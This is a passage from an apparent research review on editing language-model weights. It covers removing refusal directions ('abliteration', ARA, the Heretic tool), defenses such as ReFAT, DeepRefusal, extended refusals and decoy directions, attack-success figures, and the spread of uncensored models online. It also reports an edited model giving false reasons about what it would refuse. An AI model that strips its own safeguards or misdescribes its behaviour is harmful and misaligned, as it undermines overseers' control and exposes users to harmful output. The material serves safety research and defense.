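A stored steering vector pushes every activation equally. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, make the push depend on the activation and still store it in the weights. They train a probe to score how strongly an activation x shows a concept. The score contains squares and products of the entries of x, so the probe's boundary can curve:

f(x) = xᵀQx + qᵀx + constant

To strengthen the concept, they move x in the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is 2Qx + q. With strength c, the result is

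x′ = x + c(2Qx + q) = (I + 2cQ)x + cq

This is a matrix times x plus a constant. If a matrix W produced x, one can replace W with (I + 2cQ)W and add cq to the bias. Zhu and Khalili prove that no smooth probe more complicated than a quadratic has this property.

The earlier edits are special cases of this formula. Setting Q to zero leaves only a constant, which is a stored steering vector. When q is zero, the edit deletes r if 2cQ equals −rrᵀ and amplifies r if 2cQ equals αrrᵀ. The affine edit of Marshall and colleagues combines a deletion with a constant.

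The size of the push depends on how spread out the two groups of activations are. Suppose activations that show a concept average 5 along some direction with a variance of 1, and the others average 0 with a variance of 4. The push at x is then (5 − x)/1 − (0 − x)/4. It is 5 at x = 0, 1.25 at x = 5, and −1 at x = 8, where it pulls back an activation that has gone too far. If the variances were equal, x would cancel and the push would be constant.

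Zhu and Khalili scored models on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Llama 2 7B scored 20.4% with the curved probe, 18.8% with a difference-in-means method and 13.3% with a linear probe. The curved probe's push varies with each activation. When they replaced it with its average, the score dropped to 13.5%, so the gain came from adapting to each activation. On sycophancy, the curved probe lowered the measured preference for the flattering answer by 0.078, about twice as much as contrastive activation addition (0.040). Both changes are small on a scale where 1 means complete certainty.

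The edit can be built into the weights exactly if the activation is the direct input or output of a matrix. An edit to the residual stream generally can't be, because the stream also carries its old contents from layer to layer without passing them through a matrix. Deleting a direction r is an exception, because the edited matrices add nothing along r for the stream to carry forward.

### Which traits move

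Each of these experiments covers only a few traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) mapped 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered the models at inference time without editing any weights, so the study is only indirect evidence about edits. Their method is most similar to storing a bias, because it adds a constant vector at one layer on every forward pass.

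For each trait, they prompted the model to show it and then to avoid it, and computed the difference-in-means vector. They added it at increasing strengths, and gpt-oss-20b rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the trait. A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and rises by no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and rises by at least 10. An intractable trait starts low and hardly rises, or the model never produces usable examples of it. The table lists the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

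| Kind of trait | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as empathy (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General, such as humor (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching, such as patience (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent, such as resourcefulness (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The second column adds up to 52 because gpt-oss-20b would not produce examples of the trait "evil", so the researchers had no vector for that trait to test. A vector from a related fine-tuned model did shift its behavior, although some refusals reappeared in its chain of thought. This transfer is consistent with the results on task arithmetic, which also depend on models having a common ancestor.

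Steering affected exaggerated or undesirable styles most. In Qwen, the five traits that changed most included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination. The natural traits were mostly those that developers want in an assistant. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable, and six of those seven were natural in both models.

Default traits barely moved, partly because of how the study measured them. A trait that already scores 95 can rise by only five points. The nine agent traits rose by an average of 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b, but these small increases are weak evidence of how firmly the traits are fixed. Testing that would require steering against them, which Zeng and colleagues say they did not do systematically. Their map therefore shows which traits someone could add to a model, but not whether an edit could remove its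 patience or ethics.

They also steered Qwen with every pair of the 19 general traits at full strength. Both traits came through in 64 of the 171 pairs, one dominated in 67, and each suppressed the other in 40, even though all the traits in those 40 pairs were steerable. Xu and Sheng's two successful mixtures of styles therefore don't reliably predict whether other combinations will work.

Measuring a personality is harder than counting refusals. Ma, Zhang and Weng point out in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) that small changes in a questionnaire's wording can shift a model's scores even when the model has not changed. Anyone comparing a model before and after an edit therefore needs to ask both versions the same questions in several wordings. In the 53-trait study, gpt-oss-20b also graded its own answers, which could bias its half of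 the results.

### Removing a persona

Deleting a trait so thoroughly that a prompt can't bring it back is harder than adding one. Li, Shi and colleagues attempt this in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), but they train the weights. They measure a persona direction as a difference in means, then use gradient descent to change the model so that prompts asking for the persona produce less activation along that direction. A second training goal keeps the rest of the activation close to what a prompt for the opposite persona produces.

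Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was almost fully impolite whenever a system prompt told it to be. After training, it showed no measurable impoliteness under such prompts, but its average on four general tests had dropped from 68.7 to 63.8. Sycophancy was harder to remove in two of the other models, and stronger attempts to elicit a persona brought some of it back.

One of their control experiments is relevant to direct edits. A version of Gemma 4 12B trained with only the first goal, lowering the activation along the sycophancy direction, scored 18.3 on a scale where 100 means that the persona never appears. The version trained with both goals scored 59.2. Lowering an activation before the answer begins is a weaker change than deleting a direction from every layer, so a direct edit might still work. But the result suggests that a persona may depend on more than one direction, and that a model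 needs another way of answering to replace the persona.

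## Training refusal to survive an edit, and whether newer models resist (2024 to 2026)

A developer who expects people to delete the refusal direction can train a model to refuse without it. Some defenses proposed since 2024 teach the model to recognize harmful requests in more than one way, and others make the refusal direction hard to find. Newer open models might also resist edits without a special defense, because developers keep changing how they train refusals.

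### Refusing without the refusal direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of jailbreak prompt all moved the activations of harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. When they restored the usual level along that direction, the jailbreaks stopped working. Deleting the direction therefore imitates many attacks at once. It also takes little compute, whereas other methods have to search for new attacks during training.

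Their method, ReFAT, deletes the direction during fine-tuning. The training data pair 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. For a random share p of the harmful examples, the researchers remove the refusal direction from the activations at every layer while the model learns to produce the refusal. The loss on harmful examples is

loss = p × (loss with the direction removed) + (1 − p) × (ordinary loss)

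The model can lower the first term only by using other signs of harm in its activations. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the researchers remeasure it every four steps.

They then deleted the direction from the trained models and tested them on 400 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that the models answered harmfully. "Refusal training" means fine-tuning on the same data without deleting anything.

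| Model | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

MMLU scores changed by less than one point. With the direction deleted, the trained Llama often began in a friendly tone, as if about to comply, and then declined. But the test favors the defense, because training used nearly the same operation.

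Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, make the deletion less predictable. Their method, DeepRefusal, measures one direction r before training and keeps it fixed. During fine-tuning, it selects each layer with probability p and each token within a selected layer with probability p:

x′ = x − QM r(rᵀx)

Q is 1 if the method selects the layer, and M is 1 if it selects the token; each is 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, a given activation loses its component along r a quarter of the time, so the model can't rely on any one layer or token to carry the refusal signal. Some training examples begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

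The researchers measured the direction again on each defended model before deleting it. Attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, fell from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 78.9% to 0.0% in Gemma 7B. It fell less in Llama 2 7B, from 90.4% to 36.9%. For Mistral 7B, they reported only a test with a direction taken from another version of the model.

The probability p controls a trade-off, which the next table shows for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

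| p | Attack success after deletion | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection appears between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Raising p further mainly makes the model refuse more harmless prompts. Even at p = 0.5, its conversation quality score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

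Xie and colleagues also tried remeasuring the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and attack success stayed at 75.8%. This seems to contradict the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for the same model, but the variant differed from ReFAT in other ways. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) later tested ReFAT itself on Llama 3 8B and found an average attack success of 4.4% under ordinary deletion. Remeasuring the direction can evidently work, though it may be less stable than keeping it fixed.

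### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and repetitive, which according to Labunets may concentrate the refusal signal in few directions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) therefore use extended refusals, which contain a neutral overview of the topic, followed by an explicit refusal and the ethical reason for it. They aim to spread the refusal signal over many tokens and several directions.

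They had GPT-4o write 4,289 such refusals, mixed them with 5,711 ordinary instructions paired with answers, and fine-tuned three models on the result. Then they edited the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Original, refusals after edit | Extended refusals, refusals after edit | Extended refusals, MMLU before and after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4% and 41.8% |
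| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0% and 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6% and 54.4% |

Editing the defended models also did more damage to their abilities. Two of the three lost about five points on MMLU, and some answers became incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the rest of the model. Their activation measurements fit this view. In the smallest Qwen, the edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts from 76 to 47 in the original version, but only from 75 to 65 in the defended one.

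The attacker in these tests could compute a new direction from the defended model and choose the most effective candidate that kept at least 70% of answers coherent. But every candidate was computed as a difference in means, so the tests don't show how well extended refusals withstand other ways of finding the direction.

The refusal scores come from a judge that labeled answers as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that wrote only the neutral overview and never declined would still count as refusing. That would be good for safety, but it wouldn't show that the refusal signal survived.

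### Decoy directions

Muhamed and colleagues leave the model's refusals alone and add a false signal for editors to find. They choose MLP neurons that contribute little to the residual stream and rewrite them to read the level a of an activation along the refusal direction r. The neurons then write along a decoy direction u, at right angles to r. The amount each one writes is

s × βa² / (1 + e^(−βa))

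where s and β set the strength. This amount is small when a is negative and grows with the square of a when a is large and positive, so harmful prompts produce a much larger decoy than harmless ones.

In the earlier example, harmless prompts averaged 0.4 units along r and harmful ones 5.4. With s = β = 1, the neuron writes about 0.1 units along u for the harmless average and 29.0 for the harmful one. The averages then differ by 5.0 along r and 28.9 along u, so the difference-in-means direction points about 80 degrees away from r, and deleting it removes mostly the decoy.

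Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how far the measured direction can overlap with the real one, and the limit gets tighter as the decoy gets stronger. But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusals survive, because deleting the measured direction makes the harmful and harmless averages equal where the editor measured them, with or without a decoy. The protection has to come from how the rest of the network responds. The proof doesn't cover that, so the case for decoys depends on experiments.

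The decoy directions also need tuning, since random ones lowered attack success on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. The full method freezes the original weights and uses gradient descent to adjust the decoys so that a simulated deletion changes the model's output as little as possible. Other training goals keep refusals and harmless answers intact. This is training rather than a direct edit because the gradients pass through the whole model, but one run takes only about two minutes on a single GPU.

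| Model | Attack success without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% | 1.8% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% | 2.0% |

These results come from deleting the measured direction from the activations. MMLU fell by 1.3 points in Llama and by less than one point in the other models. Seven more models also stayed below 10%, after about ten minutes of tuning each.

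### When the attacker can adapt

Yu, Xie, Abu Shairah and their colleagues tested their defenses mainly against the edit those defenses were designed to stop. Muhamed and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows about the defense and can adapt to it, but not one who fine-tunes the model or has a copy from before the decoys were added. Decoys can protect a model only if its developer adds them before the first release, because anyone who has the undefended weights can edit those instead.

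The four strongest defenses for Llama 3 8B all weakened when the attacker could adapt to them, with worst-case attack success between 58% and 75%. Defenses that had looked similar before differed widely against Heretic's automated search over weight edits. Attack success was 85.3% for ReFAT, 18.0% for decoys and 1.3% for RepBend, a method that reshapes activations through training. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training can spread refusal over many weights, while a small edit such as theirs is easier to locate. ReFAT's result shows that training doesn't always have this effect.

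Young cites an experiment by Lan and colleagues (2026) in which adversarial safety training moved one 7B model's refusal representation to an earlier layer without giving it more dimensions. Young also reports that defenses built against fine-tuning have given little protection against direct edits.

Several newer proposals also try to hide the refusal direction. *INSEP* (2026) makes harmful and harmless activations harder to separate along it, and the refusal aliases method obscures it. Such defenses may be less useful against Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which never estimates a direction, and Young recommends testing them against edits like it. Russinovich (2026) instead accepts that people will remove refusals. According to Young's summary, the edited model then gives false information in most of its answers to hazardous requests.

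### Safety in the pretraining data

Developers could also build safety in before a model learns to chat. The Safety Pretraining project released 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different versions of the same data. One version contains only text rated as safe. Others include unsafe text rewritten as educational material, tags that mark harmful content, or dialogues with refusals.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, deleted a direction from the activations of these models and tested each on 50 harmful prompts. The model trained with all the ingredients lost the fewest refusals. The model trained only on safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts before the edit but lost many of those refusals after it. Adding either tags or refusals to that data made the model more robust. The researchers conclude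 that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal more widely.

They also tested widely used open models. Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4 9B lost refusals, while Qwen3 14B lost none. Qwen3 may be less resistant than this suggests, because in the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, Qwen3 8B answered 90.7% of harmful requests after ordinary deletion.

The procedure may explain the difference. According to the paper, the researchers centered the harmful and harmless activations separately, each on its own average, then pooled them and took the direction in which they varied most. This centering removes the difference between the two averages, which is what a difference-in-means measures. If the code did this, the deleted direction could easily have missed much of the refusal signal in some models, including the safety-pretrained ones. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that safety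 pretraining protects against a well-chosen edit.

### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young's November 2026 study tested Weidmann's claim that directional edits increasingly fail on new models while ARA still works. It covers five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. The models in four pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters each, and the fifth is a smaller Qwen pair.

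Young used Heretic to edit every model with ARA and three direction-based methods. One deletes the plain difference-in-means direction, one adds the projected and norm-preserving refinements, and one deletes several directions found with a self-organizing map. Young also applied a fourth direction-based edit to the small pair. Each method had 100 search trials per model. Among the edits with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 on the first token of harmless replies, Young selected the one from each search that left the fewest refusals.

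The test used 972 harmful prompts that were not used to choose the edits. Of these, 772 came from four public sets and 200 from Young's own collection of requests for malicious code. WildGuard, an automatic safety judge, labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Residual refusal is the share of prompts that an edited model still refuses, and Young calls removal harder when this share is higher.

The table shows the change in refusal rate from the older to the newer model, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more. The direction-based column is an average across methods.

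| Pair | Unedited models | Direction-based edits | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal became harder for some newer models, but not all. After direction-based edits, the change ranged from −1 to +37 points, and after ARA from −26 to +34. OLMo fits Weidmann's claim best. Its two original models refused about equally often, but after the edit with both refinements, the older model still refused 3.6% of the prompts and the newer one 65.0%. After ARA, the figures were 13.3% and 10.8%. In the larger Qwen pair, by contrast, ARA lost more effectiveness on the newer model than the other methods did.

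The second column matters because a model that refuses more before editing may also refuse more afterward. The newer Mistral Small refused 73.6% of the prompts before editing, compared with 55.7% for the older one, but both refused at similar rates afterward, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model refused more than the older one after direction-based editing, but the gap was slightly smaller than before editing, so this is little evidence that the newer model resists editing better.

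### How much could be chance

Heretic's search is partly random, so a different seed can produce a different edit. Young measured this by running each of the ten searches on the small pair with two seeds. Residual refusal differed between runs by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point increase after ARA was absent with the second seed.

From the ten differences d, Young estimated the standard deviation of a single run as

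σ = √(Σd² / 20) = 9.2 points

Comparing an older model with a newer one involves two runs, which raises the standard deviation to 9.2 × √2, or about 12.9 points. A change should exceed roughly twice that, 25.9 points, to rule out search noise. Only five of the 16 changes for individual methods in the four larger pairs were that large. Averaging three direction-based methods reduces the noise, so the 95% interval for OLMo's 36.9-point increase ran from 22.1 to 51.7. The interval for Gemma's decrease after ARA, which relies on one run per model, ran from −51.6 to −0.5.

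This calculation assumes that the noise is the same at every refusal rate. But a model that refuses almost nothing has little room to vary from run to run. Young's other noise model allows for this:

σ(p) = 0.83 × p(1 − p)

where p is now the model's refusal rate. The noise is about 21 points at a rate of 50% and only 4 points at 5%. ARA left the newer Qwen 3.8 refusing 40.4% of prompts, which implies noise of 20 points for that run alone. Together with the older model's run, this is enough to make the 34.4-point increase uncertain. OLMo's average increase has noise of about 14 points under this model and is still more than twice as large. That is why it was the only change in the table's last two columns to hold under both noise models.

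The ten repeated runs could not show which noise model fits better. Both noise models assume that noise measured in language models with 4 and 7 billion parameters applies to much larger ones. Under the second noise model, even the OLMo increase becomes uncertain at the upper end of the noise estimate. A second run for each larger language model would give a more direct answer than either calculation.

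### How the choice of prompts changed the verdict

Young's conclusion about Gemma depends on which prompts are used. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4 kept 49.3 points more refusal than Gemma 2 on the 200 malicious-code prompts but 6.8 points less on the 772 public prompts. Weighted by the number of prompts, these differences average to the 4.7-point increase in the table. Testing only the public prompts would have suggested that refusal had become slightly easier to remove.

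The original models already differed in this way. Gemma 4's refusal rate was 27.0 points higher than Gemma 2's on the code prompts and 5.7 points lower on the public ones. Google may have changed which subjects the model refuses, and not just how strongly it refuses, but Young didn't test this. OLMo showed an increase on both sets, of 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code prompts. Many edited models refused none of the code prompts, so there was little room for a difference there.

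### Why model families differ

OLMo 2, Olmo 3.1 and both Gemma models normalize a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets part of a deleted direction back in. When Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for this, all four models refused less often. Olmo 3.1 still kept 57.0 points more refusal than OLMo 2, compared with 61.4 before the correction, so normalization explains only a small part of the gap for that method.

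Another possible cause is the wording of refusals. Labunets found that, in a small OLMo 2 model, refusals with more varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made deleting a single direction less effective. Extended refusals may work partly the same way. Young did not measure how many directions Olmo 3.1 uses, so this explanation is untested for that larger model.

WildGuard may have been a biased judge, because it comes from OLMo's developer and OLMo's training data include WildGuard prompts. But OLMo's increase was still 32.3 points under a judge from the Qwen family, compared with 36.9 under WildGuard, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the increase.

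Testing only one editing method can make a model seem more resistant than it is. After the plain difference-in-means edit, Gemma 4 refused 90.1% of prompts, about the same as the original's 89.3%, but ARA reduced its refusal rate to 0.6%. Young cites a survey of 24 open models by Hadetskyi and colleagues (2026) in which training methods and architecture predicted vulnerability to a directional edit better than model size did. Young's five pairs of models don't isolate the effect of release date, because the paired models also differ in architecture, size and training.

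### What a determined editor could reach

Young compared the study's edits with eight that others had published for the same models. Four of the public edits left fewer refusals than the study's best edit. In Qwen 3.8 27B, the public version refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 14.0% for the study's best edit. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%.

These four public edits changed the models more than the study's best edits did. Young measured how much less likely the original model's answers to harmless prompts became after each edit. The average difference per token was 0.085 to 0.151 for the public edits and 0.042 to 0.060 for the study's best. Average scores on five tests of ability still stayed within one point of the original models' scores.

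The study's figures therefore measure what one search can do within a fixed budget, and a determined editor might do better. The Olmo 3.1 result is the best evidence for greater resistance, but it covers only certain direction-based edits under that budget. Other edits, or a larger budget, might still stop the model from refusing.

### Keyword counts and automatic judges

Heretic searches the first 100 tokens of each answer for 33 typical refusal phrases. Young found that these keyword counts did not consistently undercount refusals, although Young had expected them to and the informal report from the Heretic discussion had suggested they would. Across the 42 edited models in the main comparison, keyword counts and WildGuard differed by half a point on average.

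For individual models, the refusal rates from keyword matching and WildGuard differed by an average of seven points, with errors in both directions. When Young searched the full answers instead of the first 100 tokens, keyword matching classified 39.9% as refusals, compared with 31.5% for WildGuard. Keyword matching can overcount refusals because long answers often comply but add a warning near the end that can contain a listed phrase. It can also miss indirect refusals that contain none of the phrases.

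Editing makes this disagreement worse. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 between keyword matching on the full answers and WildGuard for the original models, but 0.39 for the edited ones. WildGuard and the Qwen judge agreed much better on the edited models, with a kappa of 0.82, but two judges can make the same mistakes.

Human labels would help settle which measure is right. Agnihotri and colleagues had two people label answers to ten prompts from 20 versions of their models, and the two agreed in 195 of 200 cases. GPT-5's labels had a correlation of 0.98 with the human labels. Keyword matching had a correlation of 0.75, again partly because it counted disclaimers as refusals. Young had no human labels, and nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models.

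The choice of measure also affects the edits themselves, because Heretic uses keyword counts to choose the best edit. In three of the four larger pairs, keyword counts on the search prompts and WildGuard on the held-out prompts indicated opposite changes after ARA.

In the four larger pairs, WildGuard did not count some of the edited models' answers as refusals, and a separate classifier judged 75.1% of those answers harmful. The remaining refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how much harm an edit enables.

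## Direct edits compared with fine-tuning in cost, reach and permanence (2024 to 2026)

People were already removing refusals by fine-tuning when Arditi and colleagues published their edit in 2024. The researchers therefore expected it to make misuse only marginally easier. Whether they were right depends partly on how much easier the edit is than fine-tuning.

### What each route costs

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) estimates that editing a model with 70 billion parameters took less than $5 of compute. Finding and choosing the direction took about an hour on four GPUs for the larger models, so the estimate holds if a GPU rents for less than $1.25 an hour. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, this step took five minutes on one GPU.

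Fine-tuning was hardly slower than the edit. For comparison, Arditi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to comply in about ten minutes on one GPU, using LoRA and 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Unlike the edit, which needs only the requests, fine-tuning also needs an answer to each one. The researchers had another model write several answers per request and discarded those that refused or were harmless, which they describe as a non-trivial effort. The edit's advantage has probably shrunk since, because models that rarely refuse are now easy to find.

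They also measured each method's effect on the rest of the model. The loss in the table is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The last column shows the loss on the original model's own answers to harmless instructions.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests refused | Replies judged safe | Loss on web text | Loss on original answers |
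|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 97% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 1% | 15% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| Refusal vector subtracted | 1% | 16% | 2.469 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned to comply | 0% | 8% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

All three methods stopped the refusals, and fine-tuning produced the most unsafe replies. Deletion disturbed the model least. The increase of 0.018 in the last column means a typical token of the original answers became about 2% less likely after deletion, compared with 8% after fine-tuning and 22% after subtracting the vector. Fine-tuning also lowered the loss on a public set of instructions and answers from 1.912 to 1.626, possibly because the model learned the style of its training answers as well as compliance. These results come from one model and one training run, and adding harmless examples to the training data might have reduced the disturbance from fine-tuning.

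Fine-tuning shares at least one side effect with the edit. Arditi and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who found that TruthfulQA scores also fall when a model's safeguards are trained away. This is some evidence that losing refusals lowers these scores whatever the method.

The price is higher for the largest current models but still modest. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the open-weight model GLM-5.3, puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200. The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 with safeguards that were already weak. In simulated tests at Anthropic, described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. An attacker therefore hardly needs to pay for an edit to get harmful answers from a model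 like this.

### Thousands of edited models

Once someone has edited a model and uploaded it, others only need to download it. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The supervisor of the 2024 project had earlier counted about 5,000 with "abliterated" in their names. The two counts measure different things, since "uncensored" can also describe a model fine-tuned to comply, and the same edited model can appear several times in different file formats. Neither count shows how many people use these models or for what.

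Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will do some of these things on request, but its creator may not have designed it for them, so it is unclear whether the policy covers it. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other edited models from the same account stayed online, including another GLM-5.3 that refused 7.5% of harmful requests in its creator's tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one and left the others.

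Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering such models to everyone. The argument that an easy edit adds little to the risk because fine-tuning already existed applies to a capable attacker choosing between the two methods, but not to the many people who would use neither but will download a finished model.

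Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, says that the edit turns a model into an "answering machine" and nothing more. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, and that Woodward considers the models useful to professionals who look for vulnerabilities. Andy Arditi, the first author of the 2024 paper, feels torn. He would like researchers to find ways to let users customize a model without either leaving the developer in full control or removing nearly every restriction.

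Some people now pay for edited models. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, Gizmodo, September 2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after the technique, which built its newest model on GLM-5.3. The company says it removed the refusals by orthogonalization and kept the model's reasoning and programming abilities, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). It advertises the model for offensive cyber work and for testing other AI systems. The model still does not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. At the time, no US federal policy required developers to include particular safeguards, and the government's voluntary framework for checking new models before release did not cover open ones.

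*Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the startup sells access to the model on its own machines and does not offer the edited weights for download. A hosted service can cut off a customer, which nobody can do once the customer has downloaded the weights. It can also reach people who lack the hardware to run a large model. Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that the company added a cheaper version in October.

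### What each route can change

Both routes end in the same kind of object, a list with one number for every weight. Write θ for the weights during training and θ* for those of some edited model. Training can reach θ* in principle. To see this, take the squared distance to θ* as the loss:

L(θ) = ‖θ − θ*‖², with gradient 2(θ − θ*)

A gradient step moves the weights against the gradient, so a step of size one half gives exactly the edited weights, θ*. For example, if the original weights are (1, 2) and the edited weights are (1, 1.5), the gradient is (0, 1). Subtracting half of it from the original weights gives (1, 1.5).

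This trick works only if the edited weights are already known. Someone who fine-tunes on examples has no such target and will almost certainly end up with different weights, even if the model then behaves much the same. For example, Ma and colleagues removed refusals from a Qwen model by fine-tuning, and its weights changed in almost entirely different directions from those of an abliterated model. The argument shows that training can produce any edited model, but not that it is a practical way to do so.

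The simplest direct edits cannot reproduce every change that fine-tuning can make, because deletion and amplification only rescale what a matrix already writes. They also have far fewer adjustable numbers than fine-tuning, which can change every one of several billion weights. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, an edit that uses one direction throughout has 4,160 adjustable numbers, made up of 4,095 for the direction (its length is fixed) and one strength for each of 65 matrices.

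Merging and the regression method of Mazzawi and colleagues reach further, but teaching a model a new field still requires training. Training is therefore the stronger tool when a model lacks an ability, as with the small Qwen models that David and Gervais studied.

A direct edit can also change a model's behavior without changing how the model describes that behavior. Arditi and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B to stop nearly all its refusals, then asked it which of five requests it would refuse. It picked the same three as the original model, but its reasons made little sense. For one dangerous request, its reason was that the question was factual and did not call for a creative response. This is a single example, but it is what one would expect from an edit that blocks one signal and teaches the model nothing about the change. Fine-tuning data could include examples that describe the new behavior.

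### When there is little to uncover

Removing a model's refusals exposes what it learned before it was trained to refuse, including any hazardous knowledge, which post-training seems to leave in place. A developer could limit this exposure by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data. The edited model would then comply with requests about the missing subject but answer them poorly.

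Someone who wanted a good answer would have to supply the knowledge. The ten-minute run on Llama 3 8B was short because the model only had to learn to comply. Teaching a subject takes text about it, which may be hard to get, and usually much more training. Huang and colleagues used 3.1 billion tokens to teach a Llama model Traditional Chinese, though a language is more to learn than most subjects. A merge would help only if a related model had already learned the material. A user could also paste documents into the prompt without changing the weights, so filtering protects less when the material is easy to find.

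Agnihotri and colleagues tested safety-pretrained models, which come close to this case, but they counted refusals. A filtered model can stop refusing and still be of little use to someone with bad intentions. A better test would measure the model's accuracy on the filtered subject after an edit, and then after increasing amounts of fine-tuning. If the data filter worked, accuracy should stay low after the edit and rise only with fine-tuning.

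Filtering probably suits some hazards better than others. A developer can leave out specialized papers on dangerous pathogens without losing much that ordinary users need, but finding flaws in software depends on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of its attempts. A developer would probably struggle to filter out that ability and still sell a good coding model.

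### Does an edit survive later training?

People who download open-weight models often want to do more than remove refusals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can strip the safety controls and fine-tune the model for a particular task. It therefore matters whether later fine-tuning restores the controls that were removed.

Glass and colleagues tested this on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They deleted the refusal direction completely from three Llama models and weakened it by a different amount in each layer of Qwen3 and SOLAR. They then trained every weight of the edited models in one of two ways, neither intended to restore safety. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples of general instructions with answers, of which about 0.1% (roughly 260) were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)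 used a separate reward model to score the edited model's own answers, with low scores for harmful ones.

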